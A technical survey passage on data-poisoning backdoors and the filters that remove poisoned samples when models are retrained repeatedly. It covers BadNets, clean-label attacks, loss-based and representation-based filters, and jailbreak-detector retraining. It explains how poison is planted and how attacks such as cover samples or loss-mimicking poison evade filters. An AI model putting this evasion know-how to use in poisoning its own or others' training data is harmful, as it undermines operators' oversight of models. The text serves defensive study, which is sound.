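# Filtering Poisoned Training Data When a Model Is Retrained Repeatedly

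## Backdoors, repeated retraining and what a filter has to do

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Without breaking into anything, the attacker submits images, files or messages to a source from which the model's operator collects that data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that if a system learns from its users, an attacker can do this just by opening an account. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. Operators who retrain often on data from strangers usually rely on a filter, which scores incoming samples and removes the suspicious ones before training.

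### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*, using 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They took pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the results to the training set. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a routine test would hardly reveal the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

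The yellow square is the trigger. Speed-limit signs are the target class, meaning the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Each altered picture is a poisoned sample, meaning a training sample that the attacker inserted or altered. The loss of accuracy was uneven across signs, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. With a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, it fell to 76.3%, while the average over all signs was still 87.1%.

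Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest firm that trains models for other people and can change both the data and the training settings. Someone who only contributes data has less power. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a separate scenario, in which the attacker controls the dataset and the defender controls everything else and may also clean the data. Filtering depends on the operator having this control, which lets them inspect every sample before training on it.

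The altered stop signs are dirty-label poison. Their labels are wrong, and anyone who looks at one will notice. In clean-label poison, the label matches the picture and only the trigger is out of place. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) stamped a trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, and the attack mostly failed. Even at a poisoning level of 25%, its success rate passed 50% for just one class. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" already contains what the model needs to get the label right, so the trigger adds nothing useful. Turner and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognise before stamping the image, either by using a generative model to blend the bird slightly towards another class or by adding small pixel changes that raised the error of a separately trained classifier. A person can still recognise the bird,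 but the trigger is now easier for the model to learn than the bird's own features.

In both variants, the poisoned samples are labeled as the target class. A filter therefore has to find them among that class's clean samples, which is one reason those clean samples are at risk.

### One retraining round

Deployed models become less accurate as the data they receive drift away from the data they were trained on. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this for a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. They trained the classifier on the first month of a ten-month record, and without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The usual remedy is to retrain the model. A retraining round is a full cycle from new data to a newly deployed model, unlike an epoch, which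 is a single pass over the data within one training run.

Each retraining round begins with the operator collecting the data that has arrived since the last one, such as files from a threat feed, user prompts and customer reports. An attacker who can only contribute data introduces poisoned samples at this step.

Labelling comes next and is often the slowest step. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that labelling Windows malware requires either reverse-engineering by hand or slow analysis of the running file in an isolated environment, and that neither scales. Many operators therefore label only a chosen few samples. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that a well-chosen 10% of the labels can approach the results of full labelling, and that pseudo-labels (the model's own confident predictions on other samples)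 improve the results further. Which poison is practical also depends on who assigns the labels. Contributors who write their own labels can submit dirty-label poison without extra effort, but if the operator does the labelling, an attacker needs clean-label samples or inputs that mislead the labelling step.

The filter now scores the labelled samples and removes some of them, although some pipelines label and filter in one step. The operator trains on the rest, checks the new model on held-out test data, deploys it, and starts collecting again. Some operators retrain on a fixed schedule, while others wait until a drift detector signals that the incoming data have changed. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, studied models that predict disk and job failures and found that waiting for the signal saved up to 40% of the energy if the detector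 was reliable.

### Three forms of retraining

Many operators add each round's new samples to an accumulated pool and train a new model from scratch on all of it. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) describe this as common, and their experiments show part of the reason. When they took a model trained on 70 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, an image dataset, and simply continued training it on all 100, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than a model that started from random weights. A poisoned sample that gets into the pool is used again in every later round until a filter catches it or the operator discards old data. Some operators keep only a sliding window of recent samples. In experiments by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, training on such a window used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history.

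Fine-tuning instead starts from the previous round's weights and continues training on the new data, sometimes with old data mixed in. With several changes to the optimisation, Verwimp and colleagues matched training from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation. Malware researchers call training from scratch cold-start and fine-tuning warm-start. After fine-tuning on new data alone, last year's poisoned samples may be gone from the training set while what the model learned from them is still in its weights.

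In federated training, a central server picks a group of clients, each client trains the current model on its own data, and each sends back an update, which is a gradient or a changed model. The server combines the updates without receiving the training data, so a filter has to score updates, or averages that clients compute from their data, and it removes a client's whole contribution. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They named backdoor leakage, in which the model gradually learns a backdoor over many rounds from the few poisoned samples that each round's filter misses. A federated "round" is a single exchange between server and clients, and one of their experiments ran for 12,000 of them. Their term "phase", a stretch of training after which the clients' data may change, is closer to a retraining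 round.

### Malware feeds and safety classifiers

Malware detection is the oldest of the large retraining loops discussed here. In the usual arrangement, which *Trident* (2026) describes, experts periodically label new samples, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier. Volume pushes vendors towards automation: Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. In the pipeline that they simulate, three classifiers examine each incoming file, one by its byte statistics, one by its text strings and software libraries, one by its structure. If the three agree, the file enters the training set with the label they agree on. If they do not, it stays out and may go to an analyst. (They built this pipeline to test poisoning, in a single step and not over many rounds.)

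Safety classifiers for chatbots now run on similar loops. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on new prompts, using the detector's own predictions as labels. No person labelled anything after the first month. The retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a detector without retraining, when both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The test was a research benchmark built from 2023 data.

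*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining loop in commercial use. The security company Sangfor sells a guardrail, a language model of 1.7 billion parameters that screens the inputs and outputs of a larger model. When the process was manual, staff found and triaged each new attack, labelled fresh data, and retrained and redeployed the guardrail, which let them handle three or four new threats a month. Since April 2026, software agents have done most of this work. Staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, which may come from customer reports, public forums or clusters of unusual live traffic. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples based on that pattern. The deployed guardrail is used to identify the difficult samples, and training starts from its weights. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, and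 six rounds took the guardrail from version 0 to version 6.

In both safety loops, the current model influences what its successor learns, through the labels in one and the choice of samples in the other. Errors can therefore pass from round to round through the model as well as through the stored data.

### The filter, defined

Let $D$ be the labelled samples that reach the filter in one round, each of them a pair $(x,y)$ of an input and its label. A filter consists of a score $s(x,y)$, where higher means more suspicious, and a rule for where to cut. With a threshold $\tau$, the retained set is

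$$R=\{(x,y)\in D : s(x,y)\le\tau\},$$

and the operator trains only on $R$. The alternative is a removal budget: the operator fixes the number or fraction of samples to delete and removes those with the highest scores, so that the data determine $\tau$. Steinhardt and colleagues give a simple instance. Their score is the distance between $x$ and the average input of its class, and they delete every sample beyond a radius that they set for each class, for example so that 30% of the data go.

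Either rule requires the operator to guess how much poison there is. Poison remains if the budget is too small, and clean data is lost if it is too large. In a round without any poison, every deleted sample is clean. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) infers the amount from each dataset. Across 19 attack configurations on image-and-text data, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones, but the paper still reports needless deletion on datasets that contained no poison. These figures come from filtering a dataset once before training, not from repeated retraining.

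An attacker can also target the filter's score. Many filters compute it from the same data they are meant to clean, while a few, according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), need a separate set of samples known to be clean. Steinhardt and colleagues compared the two approaches for a linear classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens. When the filter used the true class averages as its reference, none of the attacks they considered could push the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data added. An attack of the same size pushed the error to 40% when the filter computed the averages from the poisoned data. They studied attacks on general accuracy in one training run, not backdoors, but a backdoor attacker who can shift the reference can exploit the same weakness.

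### Four measures from one table

Two measures describe what the filter does to the data. Let $P$ be the poisoned samples in $D$, and $C_k$ the clean samples of class $k$. Then

$$\text{poison recall}=\frac{|P\setminus R|}{|P|},\qquad \text{retention of class }k=\frac{|C_k\cap R|}{|C_k|}.$$

Two more describe the trained model $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that $f$ classifies correctly, overall and for each class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that $f$ assigns to the target class $y^*$. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, Turner and colleagues define it as

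$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\left[f(T(x))=y^*\mid y\neq y^*\right].$$

The condition on the right excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula without this condition. Under that formula, a perfect model that ignores the trigger would have an ASR of 10% on ten equally large classes, so low values from different papers are not always comparable. The names of metrics also vary. *UltraClean* (2023) calls poison recall the "backdoor detection rate", and Li and Xiao's group uses "Clean FPR" for the share of all clean samples that the filter removes.

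The invented counts below describe one round of retraining a traffic-sign model. An attacker has contributed 100 pictures of signs that aren't speed limit signs, each with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The training rows count pictures by label, and the test rows count them by true class.

| Count | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training samples collected | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
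| Clean training samples kept | 3,920 | 600 | 4,900 | 9,420 |
| Poisoned samples collected | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned samples kept | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Clean test images | 400 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Clean test images classified correctly | 388 | 75 | 485 | 948 |
| Triggered test images | 400 | – | 500 | 900 |
| Triggered test images assigned to "speed limit" | 180 | – | 90 | 270 |

Poison recall is 90% (90/100). Class retention is 98% for stop signs (3,920/4,000), 98% for warning signs (4,900/5,000) and 60% for speed-limit signs (600/1,000). Clean accuracy is 94.8% overall, but 97% for stop and warning signs and 75% for speed-limit signs. The attack success rate is 30% (270/900).

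An operator in the field could compute only clean accuracy, which a backdoor is designed not to change. The other three measures require knowing which samples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like, and in practice only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know that.

In this round, the filter makes both of the errors that matter under repeated retraining. It keeps some poison, and it deletes clean data from particular classes. The ten surviving poisoned samples make up 1.6% of the retained speed-limit class, down from 9.1% before filtering, and the next round will bring more. An overall figure can hide the loss of clean data. The filter kept 94.2% of all clean samples but deleted 400 of the 1,000 genuine speed-limit signs. The problem is most extreme for rare classes. In the disk records that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used, disk failures make up 0.05% of about seven million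 samples, so a filter could delete every one of them and still retain 99.95% of the data. For a given score, moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. A lower $\tau$ might catch the last ten poisoned pictures but would delete more genuine speed-limit signs, while a higher $\tau$ would keep more of the signs and let more poison through.

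## Filters that use the training loss

A loss filter computes its score from the model's training loss on each sample. For a classifier, this loss is usually the cross-entropy,

$$\ell(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. The loss is 0.1 if the model gives the label a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%.

A poisoned sample can have an unusually high or an unusually low loss, depending on the stage of training. For example, a poisoned picture might show a stop sign with a yellow square and carry the label "speed limit". A model that already recognises stop signs but has not yet learned the square will give "speed limit" a low probability, so the loss is high. Once the model has learned the square, the loss drops sharply. It may then be lower than the loss of most clean pictures, because the square looks the same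 in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label, whereas genuine speed-limit signs vary in angle, light and background. By the end of training, a large network has fitted nearly all the samples, so poisoned and clean ones are hard to tell apart by their loss.

Designers of loss filters have therefore relied on the loss at different moments. One family of filters sets the suspicion score to $s=\ell$ and removes the samples with the highest loss, because wrong labels are hard to fit. The other sets $s=-\ell$ and removes the samples with the lowest loss, because a trigger is easy to fit. Choosing the wrong one is worse than using no filter, since the operator deletes clean samples and keeps the poison, which then makes up a larger share of the data.

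### Removing what is hard to fit

The early example of the high-loss family is iterative trimmed loss minimisation, which Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, proposed for bad training data in general. They tracked networks through training on several corrupted datasets, including one with a backdoor, and found that in the first epochs the networks classified clean training samples correctly more often than bad ones. Their objective is to choose the model parameters $\theta$ and the subset $S$ of samples together, so that the loss on the subset is as small as possible:

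$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ is the fraction to keep. Solving this exactly is infeasible in general, even for linear regression, so the algorithm alternates between the two choices:

1. Fit a model to all the samples.
2. Compute every sample's loss under the current model and keep the $\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$ samples with the lowest loss.
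3. Refit the model on those samples. For neural networks, Shen and Sanghavi start again from random weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Each pass scores all $n$ samples again, so a clean sample that one pass dropped can come back in the next.

For linear regression with corrupted outputs, Shen and Sanghavi proved that each pass at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error caused by noise. This holds if $\alpha$ is below the true share of clean samples and that share is large enough. The proof assumes that the inputs are intact, but backdoor attacks alter them, so the evidence for using the method against backdoors comes from an experiment.

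That experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. The poisoned images came from another class, had an X-shaped or L-shaped watermark, and were labeled as the target class. There were about 250 of them, or 5% of the target class. With $\alpha=0.98$, the filter removed about 1,000 images, so at least three-quarters of the removed images were clean. Across four pairs of classes, the ASR fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%.

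The result depended on early stopping. The first four passes trained the network only briefly before scoring the samples, and the fifth trained it fully. When Shen and Sanghavi left out early stopping, the defence performed poorly, because a fully trained network also fits the watermarked images and their loss no longer distinguishes them from clean ones.

The choice of $\alpha$ also matters, because keeping too little data lowers accuracy even if the filter ranks the samples well. In their tests on randomly mislabelled handwritten digits, when 30% of the labels were correct, keeping 25% of the data raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.5%, but keeping only 15% lowered it to 68.0%. When 90% of the labels were correct, keeping 75% of the data lowered accuracy by about two points.

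### Removing what is easy to fit

In 2021, Yige Li and colleagues took the opposite view in Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, call its premise the "fitting-poison-first" assumption, that early in training the model fits poisoned samples before clean ones. In the version they tested, ABL trains a network on all the data for 10 epochs, sets aside the 5% of samples with the lowest loss, and trains on the other 95% for 180 epochs. It then spends 10 epochs unlearning the samples it set aside, by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on them.

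To widen the gap before the split, ABL changes the loss during the first phase. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, give the modified loss for one sample as

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell .$$

While a sample's loss is above $\gamma$, training reduces it as usual. Below $\gamma$, the gradient's sign flips, so training raises the loss. This stops the network from fitting clean samples too closely, so the samples with the lowest losses should be mostly poison. The right $\gamma$ varies with the attack. If it is too small, the defence may not suppress the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network learns less from clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values per attack and reported the best result. An operator who doesn't know the attack could not choose $\gamma$ this way.

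ABL is only partly a filter, because it relies on an unlearning step to erase what the network has learned from the poison. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned and ABL set aside 1% of the data, so at least nine-tenths of the poison remained in the training set. An operator who stores that set for the next retraining round would still have most of the poison.

ABL and iterative trimmed loss minimisation now matter mainly as predecessors, and later work shows that the choice between them depends on how the scoring model is trained. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD), which Huang and colleagues published in 2022, first trains a network's internal features without labels, then fits only the last layer with labels for a few epochs. Features learned without labels cannot link the trigger to the target class, so a stop sign with the trigger and the wrong label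 still resembles other stop signs and has a high loss. ABL would expect the same sample to have a low loss. DBD's loss ranking is much less useful when the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. Against a clean-label attack with 5% poison, Guo and colleagues found that DBD flagged half of the clean samples and only 30% of the poisoned ones, fewer than picking half of the data at random would have caught.

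### HARVEY: training a model to be backdoored

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, is one of the filters that look for low loss. After ordinary training, most of the samples with very low loss are poisoned, but some clean samples have losses just as low, so no single threshold separates the two groups. HARVEY trains a reference model only to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and the real task as badly as possible. This model should fit the poisoned samples and few of the clean ones.

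The score is the reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x)$, where $q$ is 1 for the sample's label and 0 for every other class. The reverse version swaps $p$ and $q$. Since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, a tiny number $\varepsilon$ replaces the zeros. With $C=-\log\varepsilon$, the sum reduces to

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}}(x,y)=C\,\bigl(1-p(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

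Both losses fall as $p(y\mid x)$ rises, so they rank the samples in the same order. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that it always lies between 0 and $C$, and the midpoint $C/2$ corresponds to a probability of one half, which makes it a natural threshold. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no midpoint. When Zhao and Wressnegger used it instead, with a threshold of 5.0, HARVEY counted a sample as clean only if the backdoored model gave its label a probability below 0.7%. The filter discarded too many clean samples, and accuracy under WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, fell from 93.6% to 84.1%.

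HARVEY has four stages:

1. **Initial split.** Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest loss becomes the suspect set, and the other half the presumed clean set. Discard the model.
2. **Learning the backdoor.** Start a new reference model and repeat the following 20 times. Train it on the suspect set for 10 epochs with ABL's modified loss, then unlearn the presumed clean set for one epoch. Score the whole dataset again and split it at $C/2$. The half of the low-loss part with the lowest losses becomes the next suspect set, with a few samples added so that each class keeps at least 1% of its original number.
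3. **Second opinion.** Take everything that the last reference model puts on the poisoned side and score it again with the reference model from the first repetition. Return the high-loss samples to the clean set.
4. **Final training.** Train a new model on the clean set only.

The third stage corrects the second stage's false positives. By the last repetition, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also assigns low loss to most of the target class's clean samples. Without the correction, HARVEY would delete these samples, and the final model would have low accuracy. The third stage uses the first reference model, which has learned enough of the real task to separate them from the poison. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the ninth reference model instead, accuracy dropped.

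They tested five dirty-label attacks, which poisoned 10% of the data, and one clean-label attack, which poisoned half or all of the target class. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, each averaged over the six attacks.

| Dataset and network | No defence | ABL | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network (WRN16-1) | 89.6% / 99.5% | 82.8% / 5.5% | 88.9% / 1.2% |
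| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.3% / 99.8% | 93.3% / 34.8% | 96.6% / 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% / 99.9% | 47.2% / 17.0% | 57.1% / 0.1% |

ABL failed completely in a few cases, which its averages don't show. On Tiny-ImageNet, an attack that blends a faint noise pattern into the whole image still succeeded 100% of the time.

HARVEY's poison recall on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, averaged 99.7%, but its precision was lower, with only about two-thirds of the removed samples poisoned. For the simplest attack, a small coloured square, the reported rates imply that HARVEY deleted all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, or 9% of the clean data. The target class had only about 4,500 clean images, so it matters a great deal which classes the 4,000 came from, but the paper doesn't report retention or accuracy by class. Overall accuracy fell from 93.8%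 to 93.3%, which could hide a drop of about five points in one of the ten equal-sized classes.

HARVEY also lowers accuracy in rounds without an attack. On datasets with no poison, the drop was 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the dataset and network.

### BaDLoss: comparing whole loss curves

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) plotted the average loss of poisoned samples over 50 epochs for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The network learned the poisoned samples faster than clean data in some attacks and more slowly in others. The speed also depends on how much poison there is. Their filter, BaDLoss, therefore treats any unusual loss curve as suspicious. The method later appeared at ICLR 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

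BaDLoss needs a small set of samples that the operator knows to be clean, called probes. Alex and colleagues used 250. The operator mixes the probes into the training data, trains a model for 30 epochs and records every sample's loss after each epoch. This gives each sample a trajectory

$$\mathbf{s}_i=\bigl(\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_1),\ \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_2),\ \dots,\ \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_t)\bigr),$$

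where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after epoch $t$. Epochs in which the average loss suddenly spikes don't count. The suspicion score is the average distance between a sample's trajectory and those of its 50 nearest probes. The operator removes the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

In the main test, Alex and colleagues put all the attacks into one dataset, each with its own target class. The poison made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. They also tested each attack separately. They compared against a variant of ABL that deletes the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrains from scratch, because they had found ABL's unlearning step unstable. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by average ASR.

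| Setting | No defence | ABL variant | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | 91.9% / 79.2% | 91.1% / 81.3% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, seven attacks together | 91.8% / 81.1% | 90.7% / 63.9% | 88.4% / 8.0% |
| GTSRB, one attack at a time | 97.6% / 74.4% | 96.3% / 45.5% | 94.7% / 32.7% |
| GTSRB, six attacks together | 97.1% / 89.2% | 97.1% / 86.2% | 94.8% / 10.3% |

BaDLoss was far better than the ABL variant when there were several attackers, but in the CIFAR-10 test with seven attacks, the one clean-label attack still had an ASR of 34%. This attack overlays faint stripes on images of the target class. BaDLoss also did not reduce its ASR on GTSRB when it was the only attack (57% without a defence, 61% with BaDLoss). Neural Cleanse, an older defence that reconstructs the trigger, had a much lower average ASR than BaDLoss in the single-attack tests on GTSRB, at 9.7%.

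The method also discards much of the clean data. Removing 40% of a dataset that contains 8% poison deletes at least 35% of the clean samples, even if the filter catches all the poison. Most of the single attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned only 1% of the data, which raises the figure to at least 39%. This explains much of the seven-point loss of accuracy in the first row. Alex and colleagues warn that small classes may suffer most, because a network with few examples of a class has unstable losses on them, and BaDLoss treats instability as a sign of poison. They did not report results by class.

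### Is poison really fitted first?

Guo and colleagues tested the assumption behind ABL by training a ResNet-18 on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and comparing the losses of poisoned and clean samples after each of the first 10 epochs. They used a dirty-label attack with a patch in the corner of the image, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern as the trigger, and AdapBlend, a dirty-label attack with cover samples. Cover samples are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label.

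Poisoned samples train the network to associate the trigger with the target class, while cover samples train it to ignore the trigger. To fit both, the network must learn a more complicated rule, which takes longer. Earlier researchers had introduced cover samples to make poisoned and clean samples look alike in the network's internal features. Guo and colleagues found that cover samples also cause the network to learn poisoned samples after clean ones instead of before. After 10 epochs of training under the AdapBlend attack, a randomly chosen poisoned sample was more likely than not to have a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one.

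For the two attacks without cover samples, the assumption held on average, though less clearly when the poison was scarce. But an average tendency is not enough for ABL, because it removes only the 5% of samples with the lowest loss, and the poison has to be concentrated there. The table shows how often it was.

| Attack | Poison share | ASR without defence | ABL's poison recall | Clean samples ABL removed |
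|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| High-frequency, clean-label | 5% | 99% | 93% | 1% |
| High-frequency, clean-label | 0.3% | 70% | 1% | 5% |
| AdapBlend | 5% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| AdapBlend | 0.3% | 51% | 0% | 5% |

The second row is the most worrying for an operator. The attacker's 150 images were enough for a nearly perfect backdoor. ABL set aside about 2,500 images, but only about three of them were poisoned. Adaptive dataset splitting, a later method in the same family, flagged more images in this case, including half of the clean samples, but found only 12% of the poison.

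The AdapBlend results also show that whether a loss filter should remove high-loss or low-loss samples depends on the attack. Guo and colleagues built a check that trusts a sample only if its label matches the class the current model would assign to it, using 100 known clean images as a reference. Like trimmed loss minimisation, the check assumes that the model learns clean data first. It caught 98% of the AdapBlend poison at the 5% level and 95% at the 0.3% level, but only 1% and 5% of the patch poison at those levels. An operator can't know in advance which of these attacks to expect, so the full defence combines the check with a second score based on the network's internal features.

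This critique comes from a paper that proposes a competing defence, and its comparison covers three attacks on one dataset. Guo and colleagues did not test HARVEY or BaDLoss. HARVEY is probably somewhat vulnerable, because its initial split also relies on the poison being in the low-loss half of the data. If many of the poisoned samples start in the other half, the second stage begins by unlearning them. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY still works when less than 10% of the data is poisoned, but none of their six attacks was AdapBlend. BaDLoss does not assume that the network learns poison faster or slower than clean data, so it could in principle flag poison that is learned late.

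### Poison that behaves like clean data

An attacker who makes the poison's losses behave like those of clean samples removes the signal that all loss filters rely on. If the scores of poisoned and clean samples have the same distribution, a filter that deletes a fraction $r$ of the data deletes that same fraction of each group, so the poison share stays the same. With BaDLoss's setting of $r=0.4$, the operator would lose 40% of the clean data for almost no benefit. A partial match also helps the attacker, because at any threshold the filter then misses more poison or deletes more clean samples.

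Alex and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They expect BaDLoss to struggle if the trigger type and the amount of poison happen to produce ordinary loss curves, and they note that an attacker with access to the training data could aim for this deliberately. They did not run such an attack, so it is unclear how hard it would be in practice, particularly for an attacker who cannot see the operator's training process and has to predict its loss curves from their own model.

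Zhao and Wressnegger tested a different kind of attack designed against HARVEY. The attacker filled part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image, which the network learns as easily as a trigger, hoping that HARVEY would isolate the copies instead of the poison. The ASR stayed below 3% for all six attacks. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images. The test shows that HARVEY can cope with a low-loss decoy, but not what happens when the poison itself no longer has a low loss.

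### Many passes, one training job

All these methods involve repetition, sometimes called "rounds" in their papers, but it takes place within a single training job on a fixed dataset. Trimmed loss minimisation made five passes in the backdoor experiment, HARVEY trains its reference model 20 times, and BaDLoss records losses over 30 epochs. Each of these jobs would be one step of one retraining round. The papers did not measure what happens when new data arrive or what happens to poison that the filter missed.

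In its worst case on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HARVEY had a recall of 98.5%, which left about 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the clean set. The final model had an ASR of 1.2%, so those images did little harm in that run, but an operator who keeps an accumulated pool would carry them into the next round.

Loss-based filters also depend on the scoring network's starting weights. Trimmed loss minimisation, HARVEY and BaDLoss all score samples with networks that start from random weights, because the useful differences appear while a network is first learning the data. An operator who fine-tunes last month's model starts with a network that already fits most clean samples, and perhaps an earlier backdoor too. Its losses would have to be interpreted differently, and none of these experiments covers that case. Training a separate scoring model from scratch in every round would be safer, but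 would use up much of the computing time that fine-tuning saves. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY's scoring stages took 0.53 hours, compared with 0.42 hours for training the final model.

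## Filters that compare samples by their internal representations or by outside checks

The loss reduces a network's computation on a sample to one number. Before that, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sample's representation is its activations at a late layer, often a few hundred numbers. Samples that the network processes similarly have similar representations, so a filter can look for a group of samples whose representations differ from those of the rest of their class.

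In the traffic-sign example, the network learns to label two kinds of picture "speed limit". It recognises genuine speed-limit signs by their own features and altered stop signs by the yellow square, and its internal representations retain some of that difference. Training tends to enlarge the difference, because the square predicts the label so well that amplifying its signal reduces the network's error.

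### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the representation $h_i$ of every sample with that label and subtract the class average $\bar h$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector.
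4. Give each sample the score $s_i=\bigl((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2$.
5. Delete the $1.5\,m$ highest-scoring samples from every class, where $m$ is the operator's upper bound on the number of poisoned samples. Retrain from random weights.

Suppose that a share $p$ of a class is poisoned, and that the average representations of its poisoned and clean samples differ by a vector $\Delta$. The poison then adds $p(1-p)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. If this addition is large compared with the natural variation, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$ and the poisoned samples get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate if

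$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within each group in any direction. Rarer poison therefore has to lie further from the clean samples. If its share falls to a quarter, the distance that guarantees separation doubles.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. With 500, at most seven survived filtering. With 250, the result depended on how well the network had learned the backdoor. At most one poisoned image survived when the attack success rate before filtering was above 95%, but 57 survived in a run where it was 74%. A partly learned backdoor may therefore be harder to filter than a fully learned one, which is a concern when poison arrives slowly over many rounds. The 57 images did little harm in this single run. After retraining, the network had an attack success rate of 2.0%, compared with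 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The filter deletes the same number of samples from every class, whether or not the class was attacked. With a bound of 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, including at least 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images in total. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but a class with fewer than 750 samples would lose all of them.

### Activation clustering

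*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that looks directly for two groups in each class. It reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per sample, then splits each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two cluster centres.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the operator needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three:

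- **Relative size.** The operator states the largest share of a class that an attacker could poison, and the filter flags any cluster smaller than that. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, but the most uneven ones split 30/70.
- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or preferably one measured on trusted clean data. The smaller cluster counts as poison, so the attacker must hold less than half of the class.
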